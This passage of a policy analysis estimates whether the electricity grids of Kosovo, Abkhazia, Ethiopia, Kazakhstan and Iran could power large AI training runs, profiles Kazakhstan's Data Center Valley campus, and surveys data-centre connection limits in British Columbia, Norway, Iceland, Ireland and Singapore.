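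| Kosovo | 1,624 (peak) | −23% | 0.6% | 6.2% | 62% | All |
| Ethiopia | 3,670 (yearly average) | Depends on rain | 0.3% | 2.7% | 27% | 1 GW, or all in a drought |
| Kazakhstan | 17,724 (peak) | −15% to +13% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 5.6% | None on paper, all when many units are down |
| Iran | 70,000 (peak) | About −14% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% | All |

Some of these figures are rough. Abkhazia's averages over 24 hours the 10 million kWh that its energy minister gave for a cold day. Ethiopia's comes from a target of 32,134 GWh for 2026–27, reported by Industrial Info Resources. Peak demand must be higher in both places, so the table somewhat overstates the shares there. Kazakhstan's peak dates from 18 December 2025 (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water*). Its two margins compare that peak with the capacity available on paper in February 2022 and with the much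 smaller capacity that was working. Iran's margin assumes the 10,000 MW deficit that officials' 2025 figures imply.

In Abkhazia, Kosovo and Iran, the margin was already negative, so even 10 MW exceeds it. A grid with a negative margin may still be able to supply a new load by importing power. When Kosovo's demand peaked on New Year's Eve 2025, its power stations could deliver only 1,249 MW, according to the Energy Regulatory Office's *Annual Report 2025*. Imports filled most of the gap, and over the whole year shortages forced the country to cut only 6,759 MWh, or 0.1% of its demand.

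A 100 MW site in Kosovo could therefore run on imports, which its owner could easily afford at the average 2025 price of €146 per MWh. But each year it would need 1.7 times as much imported electricity as the supplier of Kosovo's households and small firms bought in 2025. The regulator reports that Serbia has blocked some cross-border lines, which has already made imports more expensive. If the site bid for the remaining capacity, the cost of imports would rise further for everyone.

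Imports could not support a 1 GW site in Kosovo. The site would use 8.8 TWh a year, more than the 6.9 TWh that all of Kosovo used in 2025.

Abkhazia has even less spare capacity. In 2025 it imported 724 million of the 2.48 billion kWh it used, or 29%, all from Russia, according to BM.GE. *Winter is coming. Is Abkhazia's energy sector prepared?* cites local assessments that over 80% of the electricity network is in an emergency state and that as much as 25–27% of the power is lost in transmission. A 100 MW site would need its own line from the Enguri hydroelectric plant, which would have little power to supply in winter.

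From spring to early summer, however, Enguri has more water and demand falls by almost half. A 100-day run could fit into those months, but the developer would need a use for $4.4 billion of chips during the rest of the year. At the rents in the earlier example, leaving them idle for 120 winter days would cost about $1.5 billion, so a developer would do better to build somewhere else.

Mining on the three larger grids gives some idea of how a 1 GW site would affect them. The Danish Energy Agency expected miners in Ethiopia to use more than 8 TWh in 2025, which is 30% of demand and nearly as much as a 1 GW site would use. Ethiopia could power such a site by giving it the miners' share, though that might not be enough in a drought. Kazakhstan carried roughly 1,000 MW of mining in the autumn of 2021, and officials put mining in Iran as high as 2,000 MW. Both countries were short of power at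 the time, so a 1 GW site could run there only if other people went without electricity or the government paid for imports.

A developer that wanted the whole gigawatt at one site would also face local limits. In southern Kazakhstan, the weak transmission line from the north would probably rule out such a project even in a year when the country as a whole had power to spare. A site beside the northern coal plants would avoid that problem, and Kazakhstan plans to build its AI campus there.

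### Power plants built for the data centre

A developer can avoid many of these limits by supplying its own power. In the United States, developers do this mainly for speed. Requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. xAI supplied the first stages of its Colossus data centre with hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power, and Epoch AI estimates that the site grew from 35 MW in August 2024 to 278 MW in February 2025.

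Off-grid power is much harder to arrange at the gigawatt scale. It can require a large gas pipeline, and in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Companies mostly use off-grid power only until they get a grid connection. For Meta's site in Louisiana, Epoch AI lists plans for three gas-fired units totalling 2,260 MW, about 40% more than Kosovo's peak demand.

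The price of the plant is unlikely to stop anyone from building it. Suppose a gas plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt, and a 100 MW site needs 125 MW of capacity so that it can keep running when a unit breaks down. The plant would cost $250 million, or about 6% of the cost of the site's computing hardware.

Fuel is harder to secure. At 40% efficiency, a gas plant would burn about 570,000 cubic metres of gas a day to supply 100 MW, and ten times as much for a gigawatt. A developer with a private gas plant in Iran would avoid the electricity shortage but still face the underlying winter gas shortage.

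Kosovo has a similar problem with coal. In 2025 its power stations burned about 1.6 tonnes of lignite for each MWh they delivered, based on the Energy Regulatory Office's totals. A new 100 MW unit as efficient as the old ones would need almost 1.4 million tonnes a year, or a fifth of what the country mined. The mines already produced less than the power stations burned.

A dedicated coal unit also needs backup. Kosovo's five units ran for between 56% and 85% of the hours in 2025. If a data centre depended on one of them alone, a 100-day training run would take between 118 and 180 days, not counting the time to restart after each stop. A modern plant would run more of the time, but it would still have to stop for repairs. If the site uses the public grid as its backup, it will probably need the grid most in winter, when demand from other users is also highest.

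One of Kazakhstan's mining schemes reserves 300 MW at a coal plant for miners, three times what a repeat of Grok 4's training would need. Another might supply about 100 MW from oil-field gas, which would be just enough if it were all in one place, but it is probably spread over several fields.

A developer with its own power plant still depends on the state for permits, and usually for fuel. Coal plants and some gas plants also need a lot of cooling water, which the state can ration in a drought. A government facing blackouts might order the plant to supply homes instead, but it can do this quickly only if the plant is already connected to the grid. A plant with no connection therefore gives the developer some protection from such an order, as well as from grid shortages.

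Colossus now uses a cheaper compromise, taking power from the grid when demand is low and running its own generators at peak times. This would suit Kosovo, whose inflexible coal plants often leave it exporting electricity at night and importing it during the day. A site that ran this way would add nothing to the evening peak, so the government would have less reason to cut it off.

The host country can also build new generation. Ethiopia's installed capacity has more than doubled from 4,462 MW, according to the state power company in ENA's *Ethiopia Doubles Power Generation in Seven Years* (2026). However, public grids usually grow more slowly than data centres. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, whereas expanding a grid can take more than ten years, according to a United Nations estimate cited by Kemelova. A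 large AI site could therefore strain a grid much as the miners who arrived in Kazakhstan in 2021 did.

### Dividing a run among several sites

The simplest way to split a training run is to give each site a copy of the model and part of each batch of data, so each site needs only part of the total power. Each site calculates how its data would adjust the model. The sites then combine their results and all apply the same adjustment before starting the next batch. If they take too long to exchange results, expensive chips sit idle.

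Epoch AI calculated what a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States would require. The sites would process a batch in about five seconds and exchange results in a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would need 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable and cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

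The average site in this plan would draw 435 MW. That is more than all of Abkhazia uses on a cold day, and over a quarter of Kosovo's peak demand. Splitting a very large run across sites makes it possible in a large country with many good locations, but each site would still need too much power for the smallest grids.

Splitting the work among sites would help more with a 100 MW run. Divided equally among eight sites, the run would need 12.5 MW at each, or 0.8% of Kosovo's peak demand. But the developer would need eight buildings, eight power contracts and fast connections between the sites, possibly across borders. The run would also depend on eight grids. If each site had power 99% of the time and the whole run stopped whenever one site lost power, the run would be working only 92% of the time. With 23 sites, this falls to 79%. The developer could let the other sites carry on without the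 missing one, but this makes the software more complicated.

Large companies already split training runs across data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, according to Kryś and colleagues, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby data centre buildings. Nvidia tested a similar method in 2025 on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes an analyst who says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to link its data centres.

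Without dedicated cables, sites have to exchange results less often, and the model learns less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. To make up for this, a 100 MW run would need either 50% more time or 150 MW in total, which is about 19 MW per site. With thousands of participants, a run might need six times as much computing, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the tests.

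The largest models that developers had publicly trained over the internet by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4. One of them, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters. Its participants worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so communication took about 16% of the run.

Decentralized training runs have been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, mainly because small developers can't gather enough chips. Companies that can afford enough chips can usually also afford proper cables to connect them.

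### Which sizes a grid rules out

The table sorts sites by the effect they would have on each public grid as it stands, with no private power plant. *Scaling Intelligence* (EPRI with Epoch AI, 2025) forecasts that the largest single training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, and the last row uses the low end of that range.

| Power drawn at one site | Grid would hardly notice | Possible but costly | Ruled out |
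|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Kosovo, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Iran | Abkhazia | – |
| 100 MW | Kazakhstan, Iran | Kosovo, Ethiopia | Abkhazia in winter |
| 1 GW | – | Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Iran | Abkhazia, Kosovo |
| 4 GW | – | – | All five |

The boundaries are judgement calls, especially in the last row. Four gigawatts would exceed Ethiopia's average output and equal 23% of Kazakhstan's peak. In Iran it would be less than 6% of the peak, but it would increase a 10 GW deficit by about 40%. Kazakhstan might move out of the last column if it builds what it has planned. The head of its grid operator told reporters in November 2026 that he expected a surplus of 2.8 GW in 2029, after allowing for data centres.

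The fourth premise is therefore false for a run like Grok 4's, which would draw less than 1% of peak demand in Kazakhstan or Iran. A run drawing the 300 MW estimated for late 2026 would also fit on either grid, at 1.7% of Kazakhstan's peak and 0.4% of Iran's. The premise becomes true for the largest runs only if they keep growing towards the 2030 forecast and developers can neither split them nor supply enough of their own power.

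Training a model of a given size takes less power every year. If chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year, a run that needed 100 MW in 2025 will need about 19 MW in 2030. Kosovo could supply that with little more than 1% of its current peak.

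## Kazakhstan's AI data centres: inviting a new large user to a grid in deficit

In January 2026, four years after KEGOC cut off the country's miners, President Tokayev announced an AI campus called Data Center Valley. It is now under construction in Ekibastuz, the coal town where Enegix ran the country's largest mining farm. Kazakhstan still generates less electricity than it uses, so the project is the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether a government that turned against miners in a shortage will also keep out AI.

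### The plan and its changing size

Kazakhtelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, will operate the campus. Its main partner is Firebird, an American company that opened an AI data centre in Armenia in August. In June 2026 the Kazakh government announced a $10 billion package of agreements, with Nvidia as technology partner. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley*, the package provides for 100,000 advanced chips, and the government estimates that it will generate at least $3 billion a year in exports.

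The $10 billion is an announced value, and according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Data Centers* (2026), nobody has disclosed how much of it will pay for buildings and equipment. In June, The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* described most of it as still a memorandum. On 2 October, the partners signed an initial agreement on building the site and leasing it long-term. But a ministry statement later that month, in Номад's *Жаслан Мадиев ознакомился с ходом строительства Data Center Valley в Экибастузе* (2026), puts the total investment at $10 billion in one paragraph and $5 billion in another.

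Officials have also given several sizes for the first phase. In March they planned four stages of 50 MW each, with a power usage effectiveness of 1.25, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Holds Meeting on Implementation of Presidential Instructions*. At that ratio, the whole site draws 1.25 MW for every megawatt its computers use. If the 50 MW counted only the computers, two stages would draw 125 MW. That would match Interfax's *Kazakhstan to launch first Data Center Valley facility in H1 2027* (2026), which quotes Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov as promising 125 MW in the first half of 2027 and another 125 MW in 2028.

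The August figures are harder to reconcile because the government promised a single 50 MW facility by June 2027, while ПРАЙМ reported that 125 MW would start that month. The Times of Central Asia's *Data Center Valley* noted that the government had not explained the difference. Half of the original facility may have been postponed, or officials may have been counting different things.

The figure of 304 MW comes from a larger plan that Bektenov reviewed on 6 November. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029* (2026) lists three data centres, all due to open in 2027:

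- 68 MW in the second quarter, probably the old 50 MW facility with its cooling and some extra capacity
- 164 MW for Firebird in the third quarter
- 72 MW in the fourth quarter

Firebird's share is about right for 100,000 chips, which would draw 163 MW at 1.63 kilowatts each, the figure used in the earlier example of a 100 MW site. But the site's power connection may be too small. Kazakhtelecom has acquired a 215 MW substation, and the first two centres alone would need 232 MW if those figures include cooling. The ministry says it will expand capacity to 300 MW next year.

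Most of the promised gigawatt is much less certain. The government has preliminary agreements for another 480 MW and is negotiating a further 240 MW, which would bring the total to 1,024 MW. It now aims to finish by 2029, although in June the state news agency Kazinform gave the completion date as 2033.

Asylzhan Musin, who heads the energy ministry's department for power development, is openly sceptical. In October he said that signed agreements covered only 125 MW and that he did not yet see the gigawatt people were talking about (Serikov, 2026, *Крупным ЦОДам в Казахстане указали, где покупать электричество*). Four days after his remarks appeared, the AI ministry said that customers had "fully reserved" a first phase of 215 MW. Both statements could be true, since a reservation may be weaker than a signed agreement.

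### Electricity for the campus

Kazakhstan used 124.6 TWh of electricity in 2025 and generated 123.1 TWh. The table compares the 1.5 TWh shortfall with what the campus would use if it ran at full power all year.

| Campus load | Use per year | Share of 2025 generation | Multiple of the 2025 shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 MW | 0.6 TWh | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 125 MW | 1.1 TWh | 0.9% | 0.7 |
| 304 MW | 2.7 TWh | 2.2% | 1.8 |
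| 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 7.1% | 5.8 |

The first phase would therefore nearly triple the shortfall if nothing else changed. Kazakhstan could probably manage this, since it already covers its deficit with imports, mainly from Russia, but the full campus would be a much bigger problem.

The government was slow to plan for either. Its electricity forecast for 2026 included no AI or data centre projects, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Can Kazakhstan Power Its AI Ambitions?* (2026). The energy ministry said it would count them from 2027, the year the first one opens. Leaving them out made little difference to the figures for 2026, but power plants take years to build, so forecasting demand late can delay the plants needed to meet it.

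By November officials were more confident. Forbes.kz reports that KEGOC's chairman, Nabi Aitzhanov, was asked whether KEGOC could guarantee that large data centres would not cause outages. He replied that KEGOC's forecasts already included them. According to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expects Electricity Surplus Despite Data Center Valley Project, Officials Say* (2026), he expects the country to move into surplus in 2028 and have 2.8 GW to spare in 2029, even with the campus running.

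The energy ministry's balance looks worse because it also subtracts the reserve that the grid needs for breakdowns. For 2027 it projects a surplus of 1.28 GW before the reserve and a deficit of 2.37 GW after it, so the required reserve is about 3.6 GW. For 2029 it projects a deficit of 0.64 GW after the reserve. If the grid still needs a 3.6 GW reserve then, the surplus before the reserve would be about 3 GW, close to Aitzhanov's 2.8 GW.

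The two forecasts therefore probably describe much the same grid. In 2029 Kazakhstan would have enough power stations to meet demand if they all worked, but too few to cover the breakdowns it plans for. That matters because the country lost more than 1,000 MW in a single day in October 2021. The ministry's balance also may not include the campus. If it doesn't, a campus drawing a full gigawatt would raise the 2029 deficit to about 1.6 GW.

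Both forecasts depend on new power stations. The government promises about 13 GW of extra capacity by the end of 2029, but when The Times of Central Asia asked for details, the energy ministry listed projects totalling only about 3 GW. The largest new plant in Ekibastuz, the 2.6 GW GRES-3, will open in stages between 2029 and 2032. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan's Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions* describes its construction as active, but The Times of Central Asia reported in August that it had not started.

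The energy minister said in November that average wear at the old plants had fallen to 52% and that breakdowns and other disruptions were down by 6% in a year. This helps, but the grid is still short by several gigawatts.

The 304 MW planned for 2027 will have to come mainly from existing power stations. The government accepts that the second phase needs more generation, so delays to new plants could hold the campus at about 300 MW. That would still be about enough for the largest training run projected for late 2026.

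### Cheap power outside the common market

Most large electricity users in Kazakhstan buy from a single purchaser, which collects power from domestic plants and imports and resells it at an averaged price. Industrial groups that own cheaper power plants may stay outside this system and use their own electricity. Asylzhan Musin said the campus would do this as part of the group around Samruk, the state holding company that owns the GRES-1 power station. His ministry wants other new data centres to buy from the single purchaser. These may include the Akashi Data Center in Astana, for which KEGOC has set the technical terms of an 87 MW connection.

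The arrangement should make electricity very cheap for the campus. The ministry for digital development told Forbes.kz in July that it was working on a long-term fixed tariff of about 2.5 US cents per kWh. Orda.kz reports that investors may connect directly to GRES-1 and sign contracts for 10 to 20 years.

Firebird hardly needs such a low price. At 2.5 cents per kWh, it would pay about $36 million a year for electricity at its 164 MW centre, or 1.2% of the $3 billion in exports that the government expects. Tripling the tariff would add $72 million to the annual bill.

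Other customers may have to pay more for electricity. When the campus takes cheap electricity from GRES-1, the single purchaser has to find a replacement for everyone else. If the replacement costs 5 cents per kWh more, a 304 MW campus would add $133 million a year, or about 0.11 cents for each kWh that the rest of the country uses. The full gigawatt would add about 0.4 cents per kWh.

The energy ministry says household tariffs will remain stable because the single purchaser spreads the cost of imports and new plants across the system. That may be true, but then factories and other businesses pay more. Zhakyp Khairushev, managing director of the Atameken business chamber, told Orda.kz that large data centres should pay the full cost of their connection, backup and any new generation they need. That seems right, since Firebird could pay the whole $133 million and still keep over 95% of the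 expected revenue.

Kazakhstan's "70/30" rule, which lets investors sell most of any new capacity directly to data centres and miners, is a partial solution. A law that Tokayev signed in June provides the legal basis, according to *Kazakhstan Implements the «70/30» Model for Energy Infrastructure Modernization*, from the country's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. An investor is considering building a plant in Ekibastuz under the rule, and the plant would also make the town's heating more reliable. But the published terms for Data Center Valley do not appear to require its main customers to invest in generation, so they can start with cheap electricity from an old plant and leave new capacity for later.

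### The state's stake in keeping the power on

The government has published no promise that the campus will have uninterrupted power. The long contracts on offer are "take-or-pay", so customers pay for their reserved capacity whether or not they use it. This protects the supplier's income but does not by itself oblige the supplier to keep a data centre running when homes lose power. The new law designates data centres as strategic facilities, but the ministry's description of it mentions no priority for them in a shortage. A private contract may contain a stronger guarantee.

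The state has a financial reason to protect the campus from power cuts. Kazakhtelecom plans to borrow several billion dollars for the project and is working with Chinese and American financial institutions, Ак Жайык reports. It may also issue bonds in Astana and use money from the state development bank. If KEGOC cut off the campus for long, Kazakhtelecom, which the state controls, could struggle to repay its debts. When KEGOC cut off private miners in 2022, most of the losses fell on their owners.

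The company's chairman, Bagdat Musin, expected mining investment of $1.2 billion by 2025 when he was digital development minister. He describes the new project as "transforming Ekibastuz coal into digital export revenue". Bitcoin miners also used coal power to make a product they could sell abroad, but Musin's case is stronger because AI earns much more from the same electricity. On the government's figures, Firebird's centre would bring in about $2,100 per MWh, compared with roughly $40 for an average mining farm on 6 December.

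How much of this money would stay in Kazakhstan depends more on the terms of the lease than on total exports, and the partners have not published those terms. Khairushev warns that a foreign company could install its servers in Ekibastuz, use the tax benefits and keep most of the added value.

Musin says Firebird already has service agreements with major global companies, but The Times of Central Asia found in August that nobody had announced a major contract with a named customer. The industry directory DC Market Insights lists only about 31 MW of data centres operating in Kazakhstan, so the first phase would be ten times as large as the existing industry.

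Official revenue forecasts are also hard to follow. In June the government expected the 100,000 chips to bring in at least $3 billion a year. In November it expected the project to bring in up to $3.1 billion a year and attract $115 billion of investment over 20 years. Exports at that rate would total only $62 billion over the same period. The two November figures presumably cover different parts of the campus, since otherwise investors would lose a great deal of money.

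### American approval for the chips

Power shortages have not kept AI out of Kazakhstan, but the US government could have done so by withholding export authorisation. The project has received this authorisation from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced American technology, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Emerges as Firebird AI Market With Data Center Valley Project* (2026). The article does not give the number of chips authorised or the conditions. If the authorisation covers only the 125 MW facility planned at the time, Firebird may need another for its larger centre.

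The approval makes Data Center Valley a poor example of a refuge from oversight. The American government knows where the chips are going and can attach conditions to later shipments. The American ambassador attended the Kazakh government's June meeting with Firebird and Nvidia. On 25 June Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-backed framework for secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy.

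Kazakhstan is also pursuing ties with China, however. In July it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, and the Chinese company China Energy is among those negotiating over the second phase of the campus. If the United States refused to supply more chips, Kazakhstan might turn to China. It is unclear whether China could supply enough for a site of this size, but the power would be available either way.

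### Doubts among residents and businesses

Nobody appears to have organised public protests against the campus. A resident of Pavlodar, the regional capital, told The Times of Central Asia that she could find nothing about the campus's use of water and electricity or its effect on the local environment. The government had published no environmental impact assessment by late August.

People nearby have reason to worry about coal ash and water use. At full capacity, the campus could need more than 5 million tonnes of coal a year, and Ekibastuz coal leaves a lot of ash. The data centres would also take about 2,300 cubic metres of water a day from a canal fed by the Irtysh River, though the water ministry does not expect the water use to cause significant problems.

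The campus will provide few jobs for the power it uses. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan promises 500 skilled positions, or one for every 2 MW if they cover the full gigawatt. Enegix's mining farm in the same town had about twice as many per megawatt, with a staff of 160 for 150 MW, according to Data Center Map's *Enegix Ekibastuz I*. Even if the 500 jobs cover only the first phase, the number per megawatt would differ little from mining.

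A shortage might hurt people far from Ekibastuz most. The north of Kazakhstan sends its extra electricity to the south, and Tatiana Lanshina of the think tank Agora Energiewende expects data centres could leave less for southern users unless the country quickly builds more power plants. Residents of Almaty might then face power cuts while a data centre in the north kept running. They would have a clear reason to object but might find it hard to prove that AI was responsible.

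### The first winter test

If construction stays on schedule, all three data centres will be running in the winter of 2027–28. KEGOC expects a power surplus only from 2028, and the energy ministry does not expect a stable one until 2029. So the campus will probably run for at least one winter on a grid with very little spare capacity.

KEGOC could disconnect crypto miners before AI data centres. Assuming the same efficiency as earlier, Kazakhstan's miners were drawing roughly 300 MW in mid-2026, and strategic miners may eventually take up to 300 MW from GRES-1. Disconnecting miners would save about as much electricity as disconnecting the first phase of the campus, at a far lower cost. Each idle hour at Firebird's centre would cost about $340,000, based on the government's revenue estimate. The return of mining may therefore protect AI data centres from cuts in a moderate shortage.

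It would not be enough in a shortage of 1,000 MW or more. KEGOC would then have to cut power to the campus, factories or homes, or buy expensive imports if Russia had any power to sell. Firebird or Kazakhtelecom could easily afford the imports, but if there were none to buy, the government would have to decide whose electricity to cut.

Kazakhstan has invited AI companies in while its grid is in deficit, even after cutting off miners, so the shortage has not closed the country to new AI users. It is still unknown whether the government would cut off a working data centre, and a mild winter with no cuts would provide little evidence either way. If KEGOC cut power to homes and left the campus running, that would be strong evidence that AI has a protection miners never had.

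## Where governments and voters have limited data centres for lack of power

Kazakhstan let AI developers in despite a power deficit, but several richer governments have refused to connect data centres to the grid or made them compete for a connection. These governments gave domestic reasons, and no foreign state appears to have asked for the limits. Nearly all the limits apply only to new sites, so they restrict where developers can build next but don't stop training at data centres already running.

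### Barring miners and admitting AI

British Columbia, a Canadian province that gets almost all its electricity from hydropower, stopped connecting new crypto miners in December 2022. The Government of British Columbia (2022) suspended 21 projects that had requested 1,403 MW. The province had surplus electricity but wanted to save it for electric vehicles, heat pumps and industries that employ more people. The suspension did not affect seven working projects and six that were close to connection, which totalled 273 MW, according to National Observer (2022).

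British Columbia's pause on new power connections for crypto mining was supposed to last 18 months. The provincial government extended it to 36 months, according to its *Electrical Connections for Cryptocurrency Mining*, and made it permanent before that time ran out. Like Russia's regional bans, the rule covers only mining. The *Cryptocurrency Power Regulation* (2024), as amended in October 2025, bars the state-owned utility, BC Hydro, from supplying new mining projects. Mining farms on low-voltage lines are exempt if they request less than 2.5 or 5 MW, depending on the voltage.

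British Columbia set a quota for AI data centres instead of banning them. Under the *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026), BC Hydro may offer 300 MW of new capacity to AI data centres and 100 MW to other data centres in the two years from 1 February 2026. AI projects can also use any capacity the other data centres leave. No request may exceed 145 MW. In the third year, the limits are 150 MW for AI and 50 MW for other data centres. The law firm BLG, in *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026), describes this as cutting the limits in half, but the yearly rate stays the same because the new limits cover one year instead of two.

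The province also treated unfinished applications from miners and AI developers differently. A miner who had agreed only to the first of two grid studies by late December 2022 cannot proceed. The province's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) lets an AI developer at that stage in February 2026 enter the competition and keep its place in the queue. If the developer loses, BC Hydro no longer has to serve it.

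*New legislation powers economy with clean energy, North Coast Transmission Line*, the province's announcement of the law, explains this ranking. The province cites crypto mining's "disproportionate energy consumption and limited economic benefit", and credits AI with raising productivity in other industries and helping to keep Canadian data in Canada. AI still ranks below gas, forestry, manufacturing and mineral mining, which face no limit, because the province expects AI and other data centres to use large amounts of power while bringing fewer jobs and less revenue than resource projects. BC Hydro's queue already held almost 6,800 MW of industrial projects, so power for an AI site could mean a longer wait for a mine or a gas plant.

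The jobs argument counts against AI almost as much as against mining. The main difference between them is data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data. When BC Hydro scores a bid, it has to consider where the company was incorporated and how the company will protect data from disclosure outside Canada. A foreign developer looking for a place to train a model would probably score badly on both. AI's advantage over mining in British Columbia therefore applies mostly to AI that serves Canadians.

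Norway's government announced a similar preference but was slow to act on it. In its data centre strategy, the government says that it is undesirable for mining to take a large share of the power that data centres use, and that other data centres and AI help to cut emissions (Norwegian Government). In June 2025 the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, said that mining "generates little in the way of jobs and income for the local community". Rasmussen (2025) reported in *Norway plans temporary ban on power intensive cryptocurrency mining* that a temporary ban on new mining centres could begin that autumn.

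Norway's parliament asked for a ban on crypto mining in 2024 and asked again for a bill in March 2026. *Krypto-forbud står i stampe* (Kristiansen, 2026) reports that by August there was still no ban and the number of mining centres was growing. *Krypto-krasj på Stortinget* (Kristiansen, 2026) reports nine operators mining at 13 sites.

Iceland's state power company, Landsvirkjun, acted faster because it had less electricity than it had promised to deliver. On 7 December 2021 it began refusing all requests from new miners. Bloomberg's *Iceland Cuts Power to Industry, Turns Away New Bitcoin Miners* reports that it also immediately reduced supply to some existing customers, including aluminium smelters, fishmeal factories and data centres. Landsvirkjun blamed low reservoirs, a fault at a power station and a delay in getting power from another producer. Fortune (2022) adds that miners' demand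 had contributed greatly to the shortage.

Landsvirkjun thus ranked new miners below every other new customer, but it cut power to working data centres along with Iceland's oldest heavy industry. This is the only case here of a utility in a rich country cutting data centres that were already running. It is weak evidence about AI, because foreign mining companies had large operations in Iceland and AI training was a much smaller business in 2021. The depth of the cuts and the date when Landsvirkjun began to accept miners again are also unclear.

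### Norway's pause on all new data centres

In March 2026, when Norway's parliament asked for the mining bill, it rejected a proposal to license data centres in general. Schjødt, a law firm that advises the industry, welcomed this as a "measured approach" in *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* (2026). On 25 August the digitalisation minister still opposed licensing because she thought it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment. Tu.no pointed out in *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026) that four comparable countries, Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and Finland, already had stricter rules.

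Eleven weeks later, on 9 November, the government changed its position when a new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced that it aimed to introduce licences for data centres (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026)). The national grid operator, Statnett, stopped taking new applications from data centres at the same time.

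Norway's queue of data centre projects had grown far beyond what the grid could serve. According to Statnett figures reported by the Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026), the country had 800 MW of data centres, had approved another 4,200 MW and was reviewing 9,100 MW more. Together the new projects would raise national demand of 25,000 MW by about half. The crackdown also had political reasons. *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that it might help the Labour government get its budget through parliament.

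The pause leaves a lot of room for growth. According to Teige (2026), in *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*, five parties agreed on 3 December to study a permit system before the pause ends in August 2027, and sites with technical approval may still connect in the meantime. If all 4,200 MW of approved projects connected, Norway's data centre capacity would grow more than sixfold. Schjødt cites a forecast that data centres will use 8 to 10 terawatt-hours in 2030, a steady load of only 910 to 1,140 MW. On that forecast, projects approved before the pause could cover all the growth expected by 2030.

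However, many of the approved projects may never open. The five parties want grid companies to regularly remove unrealistic projects from the queue, and to consider charging developers for large reservations they don't use. The pause doesn't stop a developer from generating its own power with Norwegian gas.

The Norwegian government has not yet decided which data centres it wants. Tveitdal (2026), in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, reports that it is considering Denmark's approach of defining a socially useful data centre in law. It intends to class mining as socially harmful. An AI site that trains models for foreign customers could count as socially useful or not.

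### Ireland and Singapore: from a freeze to conditions

Ireland ran into the same problem earlier. Data centres used 5% of its electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, and caused 85% of the growth in demand, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) by CRU, the Irish energy regulator. These figures imply that total demand rose by 25%, with data centres' use growing more than fivefold and everybody else's by about 4%.

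In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, CRU, told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. CRU denied that this was a moratorium, which would have gone against government policy. But the law firm William Fry says in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria were so strict that they had the effect of one. The strain was greatest around Dublin, where most of Ireland's data centres are.

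The near-freeze lasted four years, until CRU replaced it with a new policy on 12 December 2025. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) describes the policy as balancing secure supply, grid constraints and national carbon targets. For sites above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 MW, the developer must provide power plants on or near the site that can run on demand, and enough new renewable generation to match at least 80% of the site's annual electricity use (DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026)). A 100 MW site running at full power all year would need about 700 gigawatt-hours of new renewable electricity annually.

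Ireland's new connection policy requires new data centres to generate electricity and to supply homes and businesses as well, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). Grid companies must still consider whether a site is in an area where electricity is scarce. The policy covers new connection applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), so it takes no power away from data centres that already have a contract.

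Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land, water and energy. In 2022 it opened a small competition for new capacity, which ITPro's *Singapore relaxes its grip on data centre industry with sustainability pilot* describes as a way to strengthen Singapore's position as a regional hub. The winners received 80 MW in 2023, according to *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* (Caillavet, 2025).

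Singapore opened a second data centre competition in December 2025. Applicants had to get at least half of their power from approved green sources (Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* (2026)). In August 2026 Singapore chose four of 20 proposals. w.media's *Singapore’s DC-CFA2 winners announced; third CFA possible* (2026) says each winner got 200 MW, but the government's announcement, EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of Second Data Centre*, gives 200 MW as the total for all four. The authorities will consider a third round in 18 to 24 months.

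Singapore has awarded 280 MW through competitions since the freeze began in 2019, just over a quarter of the computing capacity at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Winners in the second round received an average of 50 MW each, which is useful for running AI services but too little to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days with 2025 chips.

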